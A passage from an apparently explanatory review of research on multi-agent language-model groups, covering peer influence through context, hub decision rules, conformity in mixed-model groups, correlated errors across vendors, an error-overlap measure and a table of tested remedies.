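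A high self-weight (α) doesn't make the agents independent. At α = 1, the formula gives the neighbours' judgements no weight, yet groups still reached agreement, usually faster than at lower values. The language models had their neighbours' reports in context when they produced new judgements, so influence came through the text instead of the formula. To remove this influence, a designer would have to keep those reports out of the context.

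Han and colleagues also tested groups in which one agent, the hub, read the others' reports and decided alone. A GPT-3.5 hub agreed with the GPT-3.5 agents 81 per cent of the time and with the GPT-4o agents 69 per cent of the time, although the GPT-4o agents were more accurate. The hub may have favoured agents running the same model, or it may have made the same mistakes as they did. Either way, mixing models among the other agents can't be relied on to make up for a weak hub.

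The best decision rule may depend on the task. Kaesberg found that requiring consensus worked better on knowledge questions, while voting or having one agent judge worked better on logic questions. Adding agents could help, but longer discussions reduced performance.

### Does mixing models help?

Mixing models can change how a group behaves, sometimes abruptly. In *Context-Dependent Parameter Modulation and Phase Transition-like Behavior in Social Learning* (2026), Horibe, Abe and colleagues had agents choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs were unknown and could change. GPT-5.2 agents soon stopped exploring and conformed strongly, so groups of them became locked into one choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents kept exploring. The behaviour of mixed groups changed sharply at a ratio of two GPT agents to three Claude agents.

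The GPT agents also behaved differently in mixed groups, so tests of each model alone may not predict how a mixed group will behave. Continued exploration helps a group notice that a better option has appeared, but it wastes effort if the best option never changes.

Kim and colleagues showed that models from different companies can still make the same errors. This may be because the companies train on much of the same text. With the error correlations that Spiro measured, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini together would be worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters.

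*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing a single judge with a two-stage system raised accuracy by 10.0 points where their errors overlapped least and by 3.0 points where they overlapped most. The paper compared only six systems, but its results tentatively support choosing models by how much their errors overlap rather than by who made them.

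Tieman and Markou measure this overlap by having each model answer every question five times and comparing all 25 pairs of two models' answers. They leave out pairs in which both models are right, then calculate how often both give the same wrong answer in the rest. Suppose one model gives wrong answer B in three of its five attempts, another gives B in four, and all their other answers are right. Both give B in 12 pairs and both are right in two, so their overlap is 12 out of 23, or 52 per cent. To correct for tempting wrong answers, Tieman and Markou compare this figure with what the other models' answers would predict.

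### Which remedies have been tried on current models?

Much of the evidence comes from older or smaller models, and two of the remedies are mainly theoretical.

| Measure | Source | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to resist peers | Hussain and Nielbo | Open models from 2023 to 2026, up to 70 billion parameters |
| Revealing early evidence | Jain and Krishnamurthy | Theory, and a simulation with assumed signals |
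| Buying better signals | Arghal and colleagues | Theory, and simulated car buyers |
| Independent drafts and decision rules | Kaesberg | Llama 3 models from 2024 |
| Links and self-weights | Han and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 |
| Identity labels | Soffer and colleagues | Open models from 2024 and early 2025 |
| Mixing models | Horibe and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

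None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may need less protection on some tasks. When four peers gave a wrong answer, Qwen3.6-35B, one of the newest models in Hussain and Nielbo's study, abandoned only 3.4 per cent of its correct answers to general-knowledge questions. It abandoned 43.8 per cent on factual questions that came without answer options, where it had no way to check its answers.
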